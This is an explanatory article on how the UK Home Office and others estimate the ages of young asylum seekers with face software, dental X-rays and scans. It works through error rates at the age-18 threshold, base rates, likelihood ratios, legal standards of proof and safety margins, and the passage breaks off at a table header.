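The Home Office ran its own test before it announced its plans. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the internal report, dated April 2025, and published an account of it in June 2026 with WIRED and The Independent. The Home Office had earlier refused a freedom of information request for the report, according to The Independent's story as republished by Newswav.

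The test used 2.5 million images and seven commercial algorithms, including some that NIST ranked at the top. Most of the images were visa and residence permit photographs, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. The report does not name the companies and mainly gives results for the "best performing supplier", which may or may not be Cognitec.

Even the best program tended to overestimate the age of minors, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was over 18. Its errors were larger for female faces and for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

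An average estimate above 18 for 17-year-olds does not show how many of them the program classed as adults. Suppose it estimated five 17-year-olds at 16, 17, 17.5, 17.5 and 24. The average is 18.4, but only one estimate is over 18. If the errors were spread more evenly, an average above 18 would mean that the program classed more than half of 17-year-olds as adults. The second case is more likely in a test of this size, because a few extreme estimates barely change an average over many people.

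This is unlikely to be specific to one company's software. In NIST's tests on visa photographs of people of all ages, 29 of the 33 programs overestimated age by more than four months on average.

### Lighthouse Reports' analysis of Cognitec's software

Lighthouse Reports also examined NIST's test results for the version of the software that Cognitec submitted on 30 April 2026. It found that the software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs as adults, and more than a third of those in the immigration office photographs.

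NIST had not published these percentages directly. NIST (2026) gives each program a results page with charts, one of which has a curve for 16-year-olds in each set of photographs. The curve shows, for each cut-off age, the share of 16-year-olds whom the program estimated to be that age or older. Its height at 18 is the share classed as adults. The analysts extracted the numbers behind the charts from the web page's code.

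The same curve also shows how the estimates were spread out:

share estimated at age t = share estimated at t or older − share estimated at t + 1 or older

In Lighthouse Reports' example, if the program estimates that 70% of 16-year-olds are 17 or older and 60% are 18 or older, then it estimates that 10% are 17. Repeating this subtraction for every age gives the share of estimates at each age.

The calculation is simple, and Lighthouse Reports published its data and code so that others could check it. The analysis covers 16-year-olds because NIST's results pages give these curves only for ages 16 and 25. The share estimated to be 18 or older is probably higher among 17-year-olds. In NIST's 2025 results, the share of teenagers whom Cognitec's earlier version estimated to be 25 or older rose with every year of age, and there is no obvious reason a cut-off of 18 would be different. The percentages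 assume that an officer treats any estimate of 18 or more as adult, and a higher cut-off would class fewer minors as adults.

Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It also declined to discuss some of the findings because it did not understand where the data came from. The journalists pointed it to the NIST page and received no further comment. Cognitec did say that every program in NIST's test performs differently across groups of people, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own differences are small compared with those of similarly accurate programs. It said it was working to reduce them, partly by using more varied training photographs. Cognitec did not dispute the figures for 16-year-olds in these replies. The Home Office replied that the software would assist officers without replacing their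 judgement.

### What a worse photograph does

Cognitec's program classed 16-year-olds as adults about twice as often in the border photographs as in the office ones. In the border photographs, people often have their heads turned, by up to 45 degrees, and a bright background can leave the face too dark. The resolution is also low, averaging 38 pixels between the eyes, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. NIST now also publishes errors by the distance between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

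Age estimates for two sets of photographs could also differ because the sets show different people, so Hanaoka and colleagues compared an office photograph and a border photograph of the same person, taken no more than two years apart, and allowed for the change in age. In eleven of twelve groups, divided by sex and region of birth, Cognitec's earlier version typically gave a higher age for the border photograph, by a median of up to 2.7 years. In 2014, Ngan and Grother had also found signs that poor webcam photographs led to overestimates.

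Some programs handle bad photographs much better than others. The table shows the MAE in years from the August 2025 results for four programs at ages 14 to 17.

| Program | Boys, office photographs | Boys, border photographs | Girls, office photographs | Girls, border photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Idemia | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Regula | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
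| Yoti | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

On the office photographs of boys, the errors of Cognitec, Idemia and Yoti are within 0.3 years of each other. On the border photographs, Idemia's error is the same, while Cognitec's and Yoti's are nearly twice as large. Very large errors are also more common on the border photographs. Cognitec's program estimated that 0.5% of the boys were 25 or older in the office photographs and 5.1% in the border ones. A government that compared these companies only on good photographs could easily miss how much they differ on border photographs.

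Cognitec has submitted a new version since these results, but the gap Lighthouse Reports found between the two sets of photographs suggests the problem remains.

### Why people just off a boat may be harder to assess

NIST's results on border photographs are probably the best available guide to how well the software would work at the UK border, but they may overstate its accuracy. The travellers photographed were cooperating with an officer at an ordinary checkpoint. Someone who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat may be wet, cold, sunburnt or exhausted, and the officer taking the photograph may have many other people waiting.

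According to the leaked Home Office report, the department had two photographs of about 500 people, one from their first encounter with officials and another from months later. The quality of the first photographs was "routinely worse". The report also suggests that stress from trauma or the journey can make people look older and so affect the estimates, but the Home Office could not test this systematically. Nor could it tell whether the poor results came mainly from people's condition or from the quality of the photographs.

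Better lighting and a better camera would fix errors caused by bad photographs, but they would not help if a 16-year-old looks 20 after weeks of hunger and little sleep. The Home Office could separate the two causes by taking a good photograph of each new arrival on the first day and another with the same camera some months later. After allowing for the time that had passed, any remaining difference in estimated age would mostly come from the person's condition.

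The people in a test can also differ from those officers would assess. The Mexican visa photographs, which produced the figures of 4.3 and 3.1 years, show few people from the countries that most asylum seekers come from. When Foitos and colleagues tested their small model on a second collection of faces, its average error rose from about 8 years to about 16. Commercial programs are trained on far more faces and should be less affected, but NIST's results show that they can lose accuracy too.

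Researchers can only measure errors for people whose true age they know. These are usually people with documents, while officers would use the software on people without them. If the two groups differ in nutrition, illness or hardship, a test on the first will not give the right error for the second. Researchers could reduce this problem by following new arrivals whose documents turn up later, though this would take time and would still leave out people whose documents never turn up.

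POST cites a 2025 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody had independently evaluated the technology in real-world settings. The Home Office has been testing it throughout 2026 and has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the results.

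## What does an average error of two or three years mean for a decision at 18?

On good photographs, the best face programs have a mean absolute error (MAE) of about two years for 17-year-olds and closer to three for people of all ages. Neither figure shows what share of 16- and 17-year-olds a program would class as adults, but a few assumptions allow a rough estimate.

### How many 17-year-olds end up over the line

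Suppose a program has an MAE of 2.5 years, overestimates as often as it underestimates, and makes errors that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then about a quarter larger than the MAE:

standard deviation = MAE × √(π ÷ 2) = 2.5 × 1.253 ≈ 3.1 years

The program classes someone who turned 17 today as an adult if it overestimates her age by a year or more. A year is about a third of a standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 37% of the time. For someone who turned 16 today, the error has to be at least two years, which happens 26% of the time. If the program also overestimates ages by a year on average, those shares rise to 50% and 37%.

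The table adds two younger ages and a program with half the error.

| Exact age | MAE 2.5, no overestimate on average | Same spread, one year too high on average | MAE 1.25, no overestimate on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 15 | 17% | 26% | 3% |
| 16 | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| 17 | 37% | 50% | 26% |

An overestimate of a year is plausible. *Panoramic radiograph–based dental age estimation in children and adolescents using multi-tooth methods* (2026), a review, found that Demirjian's dental method typically overestimated age by about 0.55 to 1.46 years in many populations, although it underestimated the age of boys in one Chinese study. In the Home Office's test of facial age estimation, the average estimate for 17-year-olds was above 18.

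The extra year raises the MAE only from 2.5 to 2.6 years, because overestimates get larger and underestimates get smaller, so most of the change cancels out. A government comparing two programs with errors of 2.5 and 2.6 years would probably treat them as equally good, even if one of them classed half of all people who had just turned 17 as adults.

Halving the error helps a lot at 14 and 15 but much less at 17, where the better program still gets a quarter of people wrong. Cutting that share to 5% would require an MAE of about half a year at 17, and about a quarter of a year at 17 and a half. Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a share measured on real teenagers is always better than one calculated from this formula, provided the test included enough of the right teenagers.

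### How a test can flatter a method

Including young children in a test makes a method look safer, as in the hand X-ray studies. The same program, with an MAE of 2.5 years, would class about 7% of children as adults if their ages were spread evenly from birth to 17, but 32% if it were tested only on people aged 15, 16 and 17.

In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 1.45 million enrolment photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to flag people whose faces did not fit their declared age. On 283,515 other photographs, its MAE was 2.94 years, and it classed 5.67% of under-18s as adults. Those under-18s included babies, and the researchers say that misclassification rates would be higher among people close to the threshold. For people aged 15 to 20, the program's MAE was 2.07 years. If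 its errors in that range followed a bell curve centred on zero, it would class about 35% of people aged exactly 17 as adults.

Some Indian pensions start at 60, and Athar and colleagues found that their program wrongly placed 21% of the people who qualified below that age. The test also treated the ages people had declared as their true ages, even though the program is meant to check those declarations. If someone had lied about his age and the program's estimate matched the lie, the test counted the estimate as correct.

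Error rates are also imprecise when a test includes few people near 18. The New Mexico test of the collarbone program included only 38 minors, so one more mistake would have raised the share of minors classed as adults by 2.6 percentage points.

### Why estimates drift towards the average age

Training a program to reduce its average error also pushes it away from extreme estimates. Suppose the people in the reference sample are 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a program's estimates are right on average at every age but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 years too. Its MAE is 2.4 years. Now move every estimate halfway towards 20:

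new estimate = 20 + 0.5 × (old estimate − 20)

An estimate of 16 becomes 18, and one of 26 becomes 23. The MAE falls to 1.7 years, because halving the random errors lowers it by more than the new systematic errors raise it. But the program now classes someone as an adult whenever the old estimate was at least 16. Among people aged exactly 17, the share it classes as adults rises from 37% to 63%. Adults benefit, since the share of 19-year-olds (aged exactly 19) it classes as minors falls from 37% to 16%.

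The program's average error has fallen by almost a third, yet it now makes the more dangerous error, classing a child as an adult, far more often. In this simple case an official could offset the upward shift by requiring an estimate of 19 instead of 18, but only if somebody had measured it and told him.

*A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (Lee and Chen, 2024) shows mathematically why models trained to reduce their average squared error overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. Several common kinds of model all did this when tested on simulated data with known true values. In one set of simulations, a standard model's predictions rose by only 0.44 for each increase of 1 in the true value. Lee and Chen then constrained the training so that the average prediction for people below the overall mean had to equal their true average, and likewise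 for people above it. The predictions now rose by 0.92 for each increase of 1, but the typical error grew by about a fifth. That could well be a good trade for a decision at a threshold, but a developer competing on MAE has little reason to make it.

Forensic researchers knew about this problem long before they used machine learning. They call it age mimicry, a term from the study of ancient skeletons. *Applicability, reliability, and accuracy of age‐at‐death estimation methods* (2025) explains that the name refers to how the estimated ages of one population come to resemble the ages of the population used to build the method. This can arise without any software, for example when dentists estimate age from wisdom teeth. If everyone's roots closed at exactly 19, people with closed roots would be 21 on average in a reference sample spread evenly up to age 23, but 25 on average in one spread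 evenly up to 31. A dentist using these averages would estimate the age of a person with closed roots as 21 or 25, depending on the sample.

Baylis, Dipnall and Bassed (2026) report in *Dental age estimation* that a technique called transition analysis reduces age mimicry. It estimates the age at which half of people have entered a stage, instead of averaging the ages of everyone at that stage. In the wisdom-tooth example, that age is 19 whichever sample the dentist uses.

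An average error of almost zero can hide the drift. Švábová, Soták and colleagues (2024), in *Dental Age Assessment Based on Developmental Stages and Maturity Index*, estimated the ages of 61 young people in Slovakia from their wisdom teeth. With an existing formula, the average error was −0.01 years for males and 0.11 for females. Unlike the MAE, these averages keep the direction of each error, so overestimates of minors' ages and underestimates of adults' ages almost cancelled out. The formula still classed 37.5% of the boys and 40% of the girls under 18 as adults, and the wrongly classed girls were only 15 on average. The test group was small, so the exact percentages mean little.

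### A lower error without better decisions

The Turkish dental study gives the clearest comparison of average error with decisions at a legal threshold. Doğan and colleagues gave seven machine-learning models each child's sex and the development stages of seven teeth. The two most accurate models were support vector regression, which ignores small errors in training, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. Both cut the MAE to 0.51 years, from 0.65 with the older tables of Willems and Demirjian. The table shows how this affected decisions about the 277 children in the test group at the Turkish thresholds of 12 and 15.

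| Method | MAE | Under 12, classed as 12 or over | 12 or over, classed as under 12 | Under 15, classed as 15 or over | 15, classed as under 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willems | 0.65 | 7 of 157 (4%) | 21 of 120 (18%) | 11 of 248 (4%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Demirjian | 0.65 | 20 of 157 (13%) | 8 of 120 (7%) | 23 of 248 (9%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Support vector regression | 0.51 | 10 of 157 (6%) | 11 of 120 (9%) | 10 of 248 (4%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
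| Gradient boosting | 0.51 | 12 of 157 (8%) | 11 of 120 (9%) | 10 of 248 (4%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

The two older methods have the same MAE, yet Demirjian's put almost three times as many under-12s over the threshold.

At 15, the new models made one fewer mistake than Willems. At 12, they made fewer mistakes in total (21 or 23, compared with 28), but more of them involved children under 12. That difference, between 7 children and 10, could be chance. It was clearer among the 1,107 children in the training group, where the researchers tested each model only on children it had not learned from. There, Willems wrongly classified 34 children under 12 as 12 or older, and support vector regression wrongly classified 56. Whether the new models are an improvement at 12 depends on how much worse it is to prosecute a child of 11 than to let off a child of 12, and Doğan and colleagues say that the choice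 is not ethically neutral.

The models had an advantage, too, because they learned from children at the same clinic as the test group, whereas Willems devised his tables for Belgian children. They might do worse elsewhere. Their estimates also drift towards the children's average age, which was 11.7 years. All seven models underestimated the age of the 15-year-olds, and linear regression, like the random forest, never gave anyone an age of 15 or more.

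Developers could train a program to determine directly whether someone is at least 18, but few have. Of the 16 main automatic dental methods that Vila-Blanco and colleagues list in their 2023 review, only two are designed to determine whether someone is above a given age.

### The same result can mean different things

Even an official who knows both error rates accurately needs the base rate, the share of minors among the people tested, to estimate how likely it is that the person in front of him is a child. For example, an official might test three groups of 1,000 people with a method that classes 20% of minors as adults and 10% of adults as minors.

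| Minors in the group | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as adults | Share of minors among those classed as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 765 | 4% |
| 500 | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 800 | 160 | 180 | 47% |

In the first group, 96% of the people the method classes as adults are adults, compared with slightly more than half in the third group. Among the people it classes as minors, 41% are adults in the first group and only 3% in the third.

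The base rate depends partly on whom officials send for testing. If they test only people who look well over 18, most will probably be adults. If they start testing everyone without papers, the share of minors may rise, which would make an "adult" result less reliable. A success rate from one country or year is therefore a poor guide to another unless the report also gives the two error rates.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

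Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with a piece of evidence. It is simplest in odds, the number of adults for every minor:

odds of being an adult after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a result is for an adult as for a minor. The imagined method classes 90% of adults and 20% of minors as adults, so the likelihood ratio of an "adult" result is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. That result multiplies the odds that a person is an adult by 4.5. In the group with 500 minors, the odds rise from 1 to 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. In the group with 800 minors and 200 adults, they rise from 0.25 to about 1.1, or 53%. These probabilities match the table, where 18% and 47% of the people classed as adults were minors.

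The likelihood ratio has the advantage of separating the evidence from the starting assumption. A dentist can report that a finding is 4.5 times as probable in an adult as in a minor without guessing how many asylum seekers give a false age. The court or caseworker then has to set the starting odds from the documents, the testimony and the person's own account.

Balla and colleagues calculated likelihood ratios for their South Indian dental X-rays. Fully closed wisdom-tooth roots were 5.7 times as common in men over 18 as in boys under 18, and 9.0 times as common in women as in girls. The researchers regard a ratio above 10 as strong support for classing someone as an adult, and none of the rules they tested reached 10. They also put the probability that a female with closed roots is an adult at 85%, starting from the assumption that 39% of females are adults. Starting from 20% would give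 69%. In their own sample, half of the females were adults, as were 90% of the 131 females with closed roots. A court therefore needs to know the starting assumption to interpret any of these percentages.

### Where the starting odds come from

The odds that someone is an adult before any test are hard to set, because officials test people whose ages nobody knows. Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen (2021), in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, argue that a probability of being over 18 is meaningless without an assumption about how old the people tested are likely to be. That assumption is always present, even when it is unstated. *Age prediction in sub-adults based on MRI segmentation* (2023), for example, calculates such probabilities from scans of wisdom teeth for people assumed to be between 14 and 23. If every age in that range is equally likely, the probability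 that a person is an adult is already 56% before the scan is considered.

The ages within each group matter as well as the share of adults. The face program described earlier has an MAE of 2.5 years and does not overestimate age on average. Suppose half of the people it tests are minors. If the minors are all 17 and the adults all 19, the program estimates 37% of the minors and 63% of the adults at 18 or over, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If the minors are all 14 and the adults all 24, the shares are 10% and 97%, a ratio of nearly 10. When everyone whose age is in dispute is close to 18, a likelihood ratio measured on people with a broad range of ages can therefore make an estimate seem much stronger evidence than it is.

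Mostad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from MRI scans of the knees and wisdom teeth of 542 Germans aged 12 to 24. They combined the findings with twelve invented age distributions and found that groups with the same share of adults could still need different decisions. Some of the odds they list must be wrong. In a group that is 90% adult, the odds of being an adult start at nine to one, and in their model a fully mature knee and wisdom tooth can only raise them, but the paper gives odds of between 4.3 and 7.3 to one. The general conclusion follows from the mathematics and does not depend on these figures.

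They suggest that caseworkers choose from a set of age distributions, based on the person's country of origin and other evidence. If good documents and teachers' testimony suggest that someone is a minor, the caseworker would start from a distribution in which most people are under 18. The agency could correct the distributions as results accumulate. In a simulation, Mostad and colleagues began by assuming that 90% of a group were adults when the true share was about 37%. After 1,000 cases, the corrected distribution was close to the true one.

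The simulation assumed that people in the group mature at the same ages as the German volunteers. If a real group matured a year earlier, the procedure would overestimate its members' ages by about a year, and every new case would seem to confirm the estimates. A menu based on nationality would also make a young person's chance of being believed depend partly on what officials had concluded about other people from the same country.

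For readers without statistical training, Mostad and colleagues suggest starting from age instead, and reporting what share of 17-year-olds, 18-year-olds and so on have the same finding. This needs no starting odds, and a judge could easily see how common the defendant's finding is among 17-year-olds.

The interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee (AESAC), which advises the Home Office in Britain, has proposed a narrower comparison. *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (AESAC, 2023) recommends considering a likelihood ratio that compares two particular ages, the one a young person claims and the one social workers have assigned. AESAC referred to this approach again in a later report on estimating age from DNA, for use alongside the social workers' assessment.

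The committee was considering X-rays and scans, but the same arithmetic applies to the face program. Suppose the young woman who arrived by boat says she is 17 and social workers believe she is 21. An estimate of 20 would be only about 1.5 times as probable if she were 21 as if she were 17, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. An estimate of 24 would be nearly 8 times as probable at 21 as at 17, so it would be much harder to dismiss.

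Comparing only two ages avoids any assumption about how many people of each age there are, but both ages may be wrong. Suppose she had said she was 15 and the social workers had said 19, when she was really 17 and a half. A perfectly accurate estimate would fit 19 slightly better than 15. An official who took that as proof that she was an adult would send a child to an adult centre.

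## How certain must the decision be, and can a safety margin make it so?

An official who applies a safety margin classes someone as an adult only if the estimate is well above 18. With a wide enough margin, officials rarely class minors as adults, but they also class many young adults as minors. How wide the margin should be depends on how certain the decision must be, and courts, doctors and immigration agencies disagree about how much certainty is needed.

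### From more likely than not to almost certain

Civil courts in England and many other countries decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so a fact counts as proven if it is more likely than not. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally avoid expressing that standard as a percentage, but lawyers who try usually put it above 90%. Forensic doctors who follow the minimum-age concept aim for even greater certainty, because they want practically everyone they class as an adult to be one.

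Suppose all the evidence makes it 80% likely that the young woman who arrived by boat is an adult. That is enough to find that she is an adult on the balance of probabilities, but not enough to prove it to the criminal standard, and a forensic doctor would report that she may be a minor.

The benefit of the doubt tells officials who are unsure of someone's age to treat that person as a child, but it doesn't set how certain they must be. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants courts to apply it when proof of age is inconclusive. The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that "in cases of uncertainty" it will always treat people as children until a further assessment. The protection depends on how readily officials admit to being uncertain, so it doesn't help a 16-year-old if the officer feels sure she is 20.

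### What each standard implies about the two errors

Any required level of certainty implies a view of how much worse one error is than the other. If p is the probability that someone is an adult, classing her as an adult does less expected harm than classing her as a minor when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of classing a minor as an adult ÷ harm of classing an adult as a minor

An official who requires 75% certainty that someone is an adult accepts odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The official is acting as if classing a minor as an adult were three times as bad as classing an adult as a minor.

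| Probability required | Where it applies | How many times as bad it is to class a minor as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | Balance of probabilities | 1 |
| 75% | US rule for unaccompanied children | 3 |
| 95% | One reading of "beyond reasonable doubt" | 19 |
| 99% | One reading of forensic near certainty | 99 |

Forensic researchers Švábová and colleagues call classing a minor as an adult "ethically unacceptable" and classing an adult as a minor "technically unacceptable". They want to eliminate the first error and reduce the second. The usual reason is that the first harms a child, while the second gives an adult better treatment than the law intended.

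But "technically unacceptable" understates the harm of putting a 25-year-old man in a home with 13-year-old girls. The girls have no say in the decision and usually don't know that anyone doubted his age. If he also takes a place that a child needed, that child has to wait.

A ratio of 99 is therefore easier to defend for a prison sentence than for housing. In a criminal court, protecting minors means that some adults get shorter sentences, and criminal law already accepts a similar trade-off when it lets guilty people go free for lack of proof. In housing, either error can harm children. The harm also depends on the ages involved, because housing an 18-year-old with 17-year-olds is a much smaller problem than housing a 25-year-old with them. An agency could reduce this conflict by housing people of disputed age separately, with proper supervision, until it has better evidence.

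### The American 75% rule

The Office of Refugee Resettlement (ORR) looks after children who arrive in the United States without a parent or guardian. If it reasonably suspects that one of them is an adult, it can order a medical or dental examination, and the doctor must report the probability that the person is 18 or over. Under its policy guide, ORR must class the person as an adult if that probability is at least 75% and it has considered the result along with all the other evidence. It may not rely on the medical result alone, and if that result is borderline, it must treat the person as a child.

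The regulation, in force since July 2024, is slightly stricter than the guide. It also requires the evidence as a whole to indicate that the person is an adult, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations and last checked this one in February 2026. An official who follows only the guide could consider a convincing school record and still rely on the X-ray instead.

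The rule still appears to apply. ORR's revision log shows changes to other parts of the guide in 2026, but the last changes to this part were made in August 2024 and were not substantive. In June 2026, ORR proposed amendments in its *Unaccompanied Children Program Foundational Rule* (2026), but these mainly concern checks on adults who apply to take children in.

Whether a person reaches 75% depends on how likely they were assumed to be an adult before the examination. In the South Indian dental example, a female with closed wisdom-tooth roots was 85% or 69% likely to be an adult, depending on that assumption, so she could fall on either side of the American threshold. The guide sets no starting assumption, so a dentist who assumed that three-quarters of the people ORR sends him were adults would be at 75% before taking an X-ray.

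*Children placed in adult detention centers* (Michalak and Schaeffer, 2026) describes an Afghan boy who reached the US border in November 2024, when by his own account he had just turned 15. He carried a passport that gave an adult's age, which his family had obtained to get him past the Taliban, and he told border officials that it was forged. They sent him to a children's shelter in California. In May 2025, ORR had his teeth X-rayed, and the report found a strong chance that he was an adult. Two weeks later he was in an adult detention centre in Arizona, where, according to his lawsuit, at least one adult detainee abused him.

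Researchers affiliated with Brigham Young University counted more than 6,000 people whom officials reclassified as adults while they were in ORR's care between 2014 and 2023. The records do not show how many of them had X-rays, and nobody knows how many were really children. If each had an estimated probability of exactly 75% of being an adult, and those estimates were accurate, about 1,500 would have been minors. The real number should be lower if many had a higher probability of being adults, but could be higher if the doctors' starting assumptions were wrong.

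To move a child to one of its own secure facilities, ORR needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which it defines as making the conclusion "highly and substantially more likely to be true than untrue". To treat someone in its care as an adult, which can lead to adult detention, it only has to reasonably conclude that the person is an adult.

### The minimum age as a safety margin

Forensic doctors can avoid starting assumptions by reporting a minimum age, which is the age of the youngest person in the reference sample at the same stage of development. IOFOS's *Dental Age Assessment* (2026), a set of recommendations for forensic dentists, includes minimum-age statements, probability intervals and confidence bounds as ways to express uncertainty.

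The minimum-age method relies on the youngest age at which anyone in a reference sample reached a given stage of development. It protects minors well if the sample is large and resembles the people whose ages are in doubt. But it does not provide an error rate, so a judge cannot tell whether one child in 100 or one in 10,000 would reach that stage earlier.

Taking the highest minimum age from several examinations is riskier when each minimum comes from a statistical method that is sometimes wrong. If three methods each set the minimum too high for 5% of people, the highest of the three could be too high for as many as 15%.

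### How conformal prediction produces an interval

The program that reads collarbone CT scans uses conformal prediction, which turns a program's past errors into a prediction interval. Venema and colleagues treat the lower end of that interval as the person's minimum age.

1. The developers train the program on one group of people, in this case 742.
2. They run it on a second group of known age, here 184 people, and record the size of each error, ignoring its direction.
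3. They choose a coverage level, which is the share of people whose true age the interval should contain. For 90%, they find the error that 90% of the second group did not exceed. It was 2.97 years.
4. They add this margin to a new person's estimate and subtract it. An estimate of 20.5 gives an interval from about 17.5 to 23.5.
5. They compare the lower end with the legal threshold. Since 17.5 is under 18, they class this person as a minor. With an 80% interval, the margin would be 2.09 years and the lower end 18.4, so they would class the same person as an adult.

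This works because a new person's error, if he comes from the same population as the second group, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of their errors. So there is a roughly 90% chance that it is among the smallest 90%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and nobody needs to understand how the network arrives at its estimates.

However, the program's errors on the second group must be typical of its errors on new people, and here they probably were not. Venema and colleagues had already used the same 184 people to choose between designs, which favours designs that happen to work well on those people. The program's mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.34 years for them but 1.55 for the 232 people in the test group. If larger errors grew in the same proportion, the 90% interval would contain the true age of only about 85% of new people. The second group and the test group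 came from the same New Mexico collection, so living teenagers from other countries may differ more from the second group than the test group did.

### What the margin did at 18

The test group had 38 minors and 194 adults. When the program classed everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more as an adult, it correctly classified 96% of the adults but only 26% of the minors. The table shows the errors with this cutoff and with increasingly wide intervals. The table's numbers of adults are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

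| Interval | Margin in years | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 of 38 (74%) | about 8 of 194 (4%) |
| 60% | 1.44 | 7 of 38 (18%) | about 35 of 194 (18%) |
| 80% | 2.09 | 3 of 38 (8%) | about 54 of 194 (28%) |
| 90% | 2.97 | 1 of 38 (3%) | about 74 of 194 (38%) |
| 95% | 3.72 | 0 of 38 | about 93 of 194 (48%) |
| 99% | 5.60 | 0 of 38 | about 165 of 194 (85%) |

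Using a cut-off of 18 with no margin misclassified many more minors as adults than the average error would suggest. A program with an MAE of 1.55 years that did not overestimate on average would class about 30% of people aged exactly 17 as adults, and fewer of those who were younger. This program's estimates are skewed towards the average age in its training data, about 21, so it overestimates the age of most minors. The first year or so of the safety margin largely offsets this overestimation.

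Two common measures of success would not have revealed the problem. The plain cut classified about 85% of the people in the test correctly, compared with 59% for the 95% interval. Of those the plain cut classed as adults, 87% were adults. An expert who reported that 87% as the probability that a person is an adult would easily clear the American threshold of 75%, even though the program misclassified three-quarters of the minors. The figure is high mainly because so many of the people tested were adults. Classing all 232 people as adults without looking at a scan would have been correct 84% of the time.

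Each widening of the margin protects fewer additional minors. Going from no interval to a 60% interval prevents 21 minors from being classed as adults but causes about 27 more adults to be classed as minors, or roughly one adult for each minor. The ratio rises to about ten adults per minor when going from 80% to 90%, and to about 20 from 90% to 95%. In a group like this one, the 95% interval is therefore worth choosing over the 90% interval only if classing a minor as an adult is about 20 times as bad as the opposite error. The ratio would be lower in a group with more minors and higher in one with fewer.

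### Why no errors among 38 minors is weak evidence

The 95% interval made no errors with minors, and Venema and colleagues conclude that wider intervals offer no practical advantage in their data. But a program that makes occasional errors can easily get through 38 cases without one. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors is:

(1 − p)³⁸

If the program classed 7.6% of minors as adults, it would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in this test, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. For the 90% interval, which produced one error, the limit is about 12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% would require the program to classify about 300 minors correctly in a row. Most of them should be 16 or 17.

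Another weakness of 90% coverage is that it applies to the whole group and not to minors alone. A 90% interval may miss the true age of 10% of people, which would be 23 people in a group of 232. If all 23 were minors, the interval would miss the true age of 61% of the minors, yet coverage for the whole group would still be 90%. Some of those errors would be harmless. If the program estimates a 15-year-old at 19, the 90% interval starts at 16.0, which is too high but still classes him as a minor. The concern is greatest for 17-year-olds, because a large overestimate can easily put their whole interval above the threshold.

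A developer can set the cut-off to limit the risk that a minor is classified as an adult. If the developer runs the program on 99 minors and uses the highest estimate as the cut-off, a new minor from the same population has a one in 100 chance of an estimate above it, because he is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. This method needs only scans of minors, and no assumption about how many of the people tested are adults. But the cut-off depends entirely on one minor's scan, and an unusual collarbone could push it so high that the program would classify hardly any adults as adults. The risk would also be higher than one in 100 for someone who is nearly 18, because the figure is an average over minors of all ages.

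### When a method cannot see far enough

A safety margin works only if the body is still changing at the ages above the threshold. Dallora, Sanmartin Berglund and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Age Assessment of Youth and Young Adults Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, using an early program that estimated age from MRI scans of the knee. They scanned 402 volunteers in Sweden, aged 14 to 21, and tested cut-offs above 18. The counts in the table come from their percentages.

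| Group | Cut-off | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 18.00 | 10 of 104 (10%) | 5 of 117 (4%) |
| Males | 18.73 | 2 of 104 (2%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Females | 18.00 | 23 of 100 (23%) | 9 of 81 (11%) |
| Females | 19.11 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |

For males, the higher cut-off prevented most of the dangerous errors, in which minors are classed as adults, while misclassifying relatively few adults as minors. For females, it classed more than half of the adults as minors. The program could detect no further changes in women's knees after about age 19 and a half, so its estimates for 20- and 21-year-old women averaged 19.0. The cut-off of 19.11 was above that average, and raising it a little more would have classed nearly every woman as a minor.

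The results were very good for their time, but they overstate the method's accuracy. The team scanned everyone within six months after a birthday, so the sample included nobody between 17 and a half and 18, the hardest minors to classify. They also seem to have chosen the higher cut-offs using the same people whose results they report, so the method would probably make more errors on new people.

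Dallora and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier program that used MRI scans of the hand and was tested on males aged 13 to 25. When its developers reduced the share of minors classed as adults from 5% to 1%, the share of adults classed as minors rose from 27.5% to 67.2%.

### Challenge ages, and why they work in shops

In facial age estimation, the margin is usually a challenge age, a fixed cut-off above the legal threshold. If the challenge age is 20, the operator treats anyone whose estimated age is below 20 as a possible minor. UK immigration officers already apply a rough margin by eye, since they are supposed to treat a new arrival as an adult only if the person looks significantly over 18.

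The table shows the effects of different challenge ages for the imagined face program with an MAE of 2.5 years, no average overestimate and errors that follow a bell curve.

| Challenge age | People aged exactly 17 classed as adults | People aged exactly 20 classed as minors | People aged exactly 25 classed as minors |
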